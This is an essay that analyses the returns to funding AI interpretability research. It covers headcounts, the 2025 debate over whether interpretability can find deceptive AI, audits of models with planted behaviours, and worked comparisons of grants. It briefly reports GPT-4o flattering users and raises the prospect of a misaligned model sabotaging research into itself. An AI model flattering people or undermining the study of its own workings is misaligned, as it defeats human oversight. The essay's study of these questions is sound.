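The available counts of interpretability researchers are guesses from 2025. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, from mid-2025, puts the number working full-time worldwide at under 150. Nanda spoke of "a couple of hundred people" that July. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 full-time equivalents, but counts only researchers who pursue practical goals instead of full reverse-engineering. It defines that category loosely, giving Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David Chalmers as examples.

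None of these sources explains its method in detail, and their totals may differ mostly because they count different people. A doctoral student who spends half the week on probes could be included in one total but not another. Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty with chess programs, where the input could be counted as only the people who work on the best programs or as everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing.

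Funding totals are harder to find than headcounts. If 150 to 200 researchers each cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and some compute, the total would be $45 million to $60 million a year. The real figure could be several times higher, because AI companies pay much larger salaries and use far more compute. Paper counts are also hard to interpret, since an increase might mostly reflect greater use of agents, which can now write papers.

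Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If 10 people became 200, the square-root rule predicts that annual output grew to about 4.5 times its earlier level. Nobody can check this, because the field has no agreed measure of output.

### What people expected in 2025, and the record since

The best-known call for more investment is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay proposes something like a brain scan for AI models that would be highly likely to find flaws such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Amodei would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. This confidence was based on recent successes. Researchers had gone from interpreting a few neurons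 to finding 30 million features and then tracing circuits, and some teams had used these tools to find a problem that colleagues had deliberately put into a model.

With 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic's goal looks distant. In the March 2026 test on 56 models, each with a single planted behaviour, the tools that helped an auditing agent most didn't examine the model's internals. Real problems may well be harder to find than planted ones. The deadline may be the end of 2027, which would leave another year, and nobody can settle the longer bet before 2030. Amodei's expectation that software would take over some of the work on circuits has held up better, since language models now label attribution graphs about as well as people do.

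A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, called the returns so far "roughly nonexistent" and recommended putting fewer resources into the field. They review its methods in turn. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another dataset. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months on one circuit in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and its explanation worked less well when the question format changed slightly. Later, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

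They also argue that no explanation short enough for a person to grasp could describe a model whose weights fill terabytes. A short explanation would have to leave out rare cases, and those are often the dangerous ones. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop.

Later results support much of this criticism. The vector that repaired Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a direction across many neurons, and autoencoders did no better. The number of neurons needed for a full prediction also grows with the size of the model. But the argument about length applies to explanations of a whole model. Six neurons can account for most of the choice of a vowel after "an", and an investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a computer doesn't need to know how it writes French. Such work also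 need not take months, as it did for Chinchilla, because attribution graphs can shorten it to hours.

A funder couldn't predict what additional money would bring from past returns alone, even if those were estimated correctly. Returns may have been low because the methods can't work, in which case more money would be wasted, or because a few dozen people spent years building tools that are only now ready to use. Hendrycks and Hiscott assume the first explanation, but a list of failed methods is consistent with both.

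In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), Christopher Potts answered such critics with examples of interpretability improving models. In 2013 researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to build a better one. The discovery of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, led to better designs for an alternative to the transformer. Potts also credits the study of how models represent word order with helping them handle very long texts. This last example relies on a broad definition of interpretability that includes nearly all careful analysis of a network, and a funder who pays for circuit research can't expect the results of that whole field.

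On safety, Potts largely agreed with the critics. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, neither step required finding a circuit in the model. Potts wrote, "I still don't have a success story to point to here." The Sonnet 4.5 project later that year and Goodfire's work with Ai2's training data are reasonable candidates, but both are fairly small successes and needed access that few outsiders have.

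Nanda, who once expected more from the field, now thinks its most ambitious aim probably can't be achieved. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either interpretability or behavioural tests can provide it for AI much smarter than people. Researchers can't rule out a deceptive thought in the part of the network they haven't explained. Nanda favours using many imperfect methods together, because an unreliable detector is still useful if its mistakes differ from those of other safeguards.

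This view fits the evidence best so far, partly because it predicts little. Interpretability has helped in particular cases, but every technique still scores zero on the strictest tests of a full explanation. Nanda was less sure about a future with huge numbers of automated researchers, which could, for example, inspect every feature in an autoencoder. Agents have since begun that kind of work, though people still have to check it. Nanda and Amodei disagree less than they seem to, because a method could find most problems and still be far from 99.9% reliable.

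Goodfire expects "scaling laws" to emerge soon, which would let researchers predict how much more interpretable a given amount of compute would make a model. It points out that simple methods that use compute well have repeatedly outperformed others elsewhere in machine learning, and that researchers can experiment on a network without limit. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it benefits if investors believe this.

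One such law exists, but it predicts an autoencoder's training loss, which is a poor guide to how useful the autoencoder is. A better law would relate compute to the share of hidden problems that researchers find. Running many copies of Anthropic's auditing agent raised its success rate on one hidden goal, but two points for one model are too few to establish such a law. If compute can't replace human checking, which Goodfire considers the main limit on its agents' experiments, the curve will flatten as it does in the table above. If Cammarata is right to be optimistic about readable neurons, which other researchers dispute, parts to study would be easier to find, but the limit from human checking would remain.

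### Models change while people study them

Interpretability results also have to arrive in time. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that researchers study existing models while the danger comes from the next one. If AI development speeds up, a new model with a different internal design might appear every few months, and old findings could create a false sense of security.

Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months, and 70% of what researchers learn about one model holds for the next. A year-long project spans three releases, so only $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$ of its findings still apply when it ends, compared with 70% for a four-month project. A team that cuts its projects from a year to four months completes three times as many, and about twice as many of each project's findings still apply, so it ends up with about six times as many usable findings. These numbers are made up, but they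 illustrate why finishing sooner can matter more than the number of results.

Findings also differ in how long they stay useful. Knowing what one attention head does in one model may be worthless a year later, whereas researchers can refit a method such as the J-lens to each new model, though it may not work as well there.

Even ten times as many researchers might not finish the work before powerful AI arrives. Suppose Amodei's five to ten years describes a fixed amount of work at the pace of 2025. Under the square-root rule, a field that grew tenfold in April 2025 would finish in 1.6 to 3.2 years, between late 2026 and the middle of 2028. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and nobody could have trained that many researchers overnight. This is partly why Amodei also wants to gain time through export controls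 on chips, which would give democracies a lead of a year or two, some of which they could use for safety work.

The rest of AI research is growing quickly as well. In the equation at the start of this section, steady progress requires

$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth of } I$$

Cunningham and colleagues take the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ to be about 1 for AI as a whole, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Staff at the leading companies grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025. If interpretability grew from 10 people to 200 in five years, it grew by a factor of about 1.8 each year. That would be fast by the standards of most sciences, but slower than the companies' growth.

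Nanda replied to Wiblin that automation speeds up interpretability too. In July 2025 Nanda thought interpretability might be gaining more than model building, because coding assistants were better at writing small new programs than at working in the huge shared codebases that companies use for training. Evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that agents have since become useful in those codebases as well, so any such advantage has probably shrunk. Nanda also warned that a misaligned model could sabotage research into its own workings, which is easier where results depend on judgement.

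### Comparing four grants

A funder could spend $300,000 on a researcher for a year, on compute, on a shared tool or on a benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues explain an economic rule that helps compare the first two. If a team spends its money as efficiently as possible, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity, the percentage by which output grows when the team has 1% more of that input. If such a team spends 90% on staff and 10% on compute, 1% more staff would raise output by 0.9%, and 1% more compute would raise it by 0.1%. The extra staff would cost nine times as much, so a dollar brings the same gain either way.

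For such a team, the funder may as well give money without conditions. The choice matters when the team can't spend freely, for example because its other grants cover salaries but not GPUs. A grant of this size also can't buy some inputs, such as access to the internals of an unreleased model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest finding out which case applies by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. They propose this for AI companies, but the same questions would work equally well for an interpretability team. An experiment that gave teams random amounts of staff and compute would be more reliable but much more expensive.

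Suppose a team has 12 researchers, who cost $3.6 million a year, and spends $300,000 on compute. Its manager expects 50% more output from twice the researchers, 15% more from twice the compute and 80% more from both. An elasticity for staff follows from the first answer:

$$\frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 2} = 0.585$$

Hiring a thirteenth researcher increases the staff by 8.3%, which raises output by $1.083^{0.585} - 1 = 4.8\%$, or about 0.6 of what an average member of the team produces. The manager expects that spending the same $300,000 to double the compute would raise output by 15%, or the work of 1.8 average researchers, so compute is the better purchase for this team. Hiring would be better if the manager expected only a 3% gain from doubling the compute.

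A shared tool saves time for many teams. If an engineer spends a year on software that saves 60 researchers 50 hours each, the total is 3,000 hours, or one and a half working years. If those hours are valued at the same rate as a new researcher's time, they equal about 0.9 of an average researcher's year.

A benchmark can save time by showing researchers that their approach isn't working. Suppose 20 researchers are working on a method that can't beat a simple baseline, and a new benchmark has a 10% chance of making them stop six months sooner. The expected saving is one researcher-year, worth about 0.6 at the same rate.

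| What $300,000 buys (illustrative) | Gain, in years of an average researcher's output | When it matches hiring |
|---|---|---|
| One more researcher for a year | 0.6 | |
| Twice the compute for a team of 12 | 1.8 | Output rises by 4.8% |
| A tool that saves 60 people 50 hours each | 0.9 | Users save 2,000 hours in total |
| A benchmark with a 10% chance of redirecting 20 people | 0.6 | The chance is 10% |

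The conditions in the right-hand column are more useful than the gains, because a funder can ask whether each one is realistic. For compute, the manager can list the experiments the team would run and say who would check them. For a tool, the funder can look at how people have used similar software, such as Anthropic's circuit-tracing website, though producing graphs saves no time if nobody reads them. Goodfire has released its notebook software and a set of interpretability tasks for agents, so a funder should also ask whether a new tool would add anything to what is already free.

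AxBench and Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with simple probes are partial precedents for the benchmark. Either could have saved far more than one researcher-year if it had appeared a year earlier. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing could just as easily misdirect 20 people, and agents that optimise for it would make the mistake faster.

A good researcher may stay in the field for decades and train others, so a single year doesn't capture the full effect of hiring one. But Nanda thinks that interpretability already attracts more than its share of people who want to work on AI safety, because the problems are appealing and the teaching materials are good. If a new researcher would otherwise have worked on a more neglected problem, the funder should subtract what that work would have achieved from the value of the hire. Nanda adds that someone who is much better suited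 to interpretability should still do it.

The funder also has to consider when each benefit arrives. If a tool works with only one model and takes eight months to build, two new models will be out by the time it is ready. If the tool keeps 70% of its value with each release, the rate used earlier, its value falls from 0.9 to about 0.4. That is less than the value of the researcher, who could have switched to the new model in the meantime.
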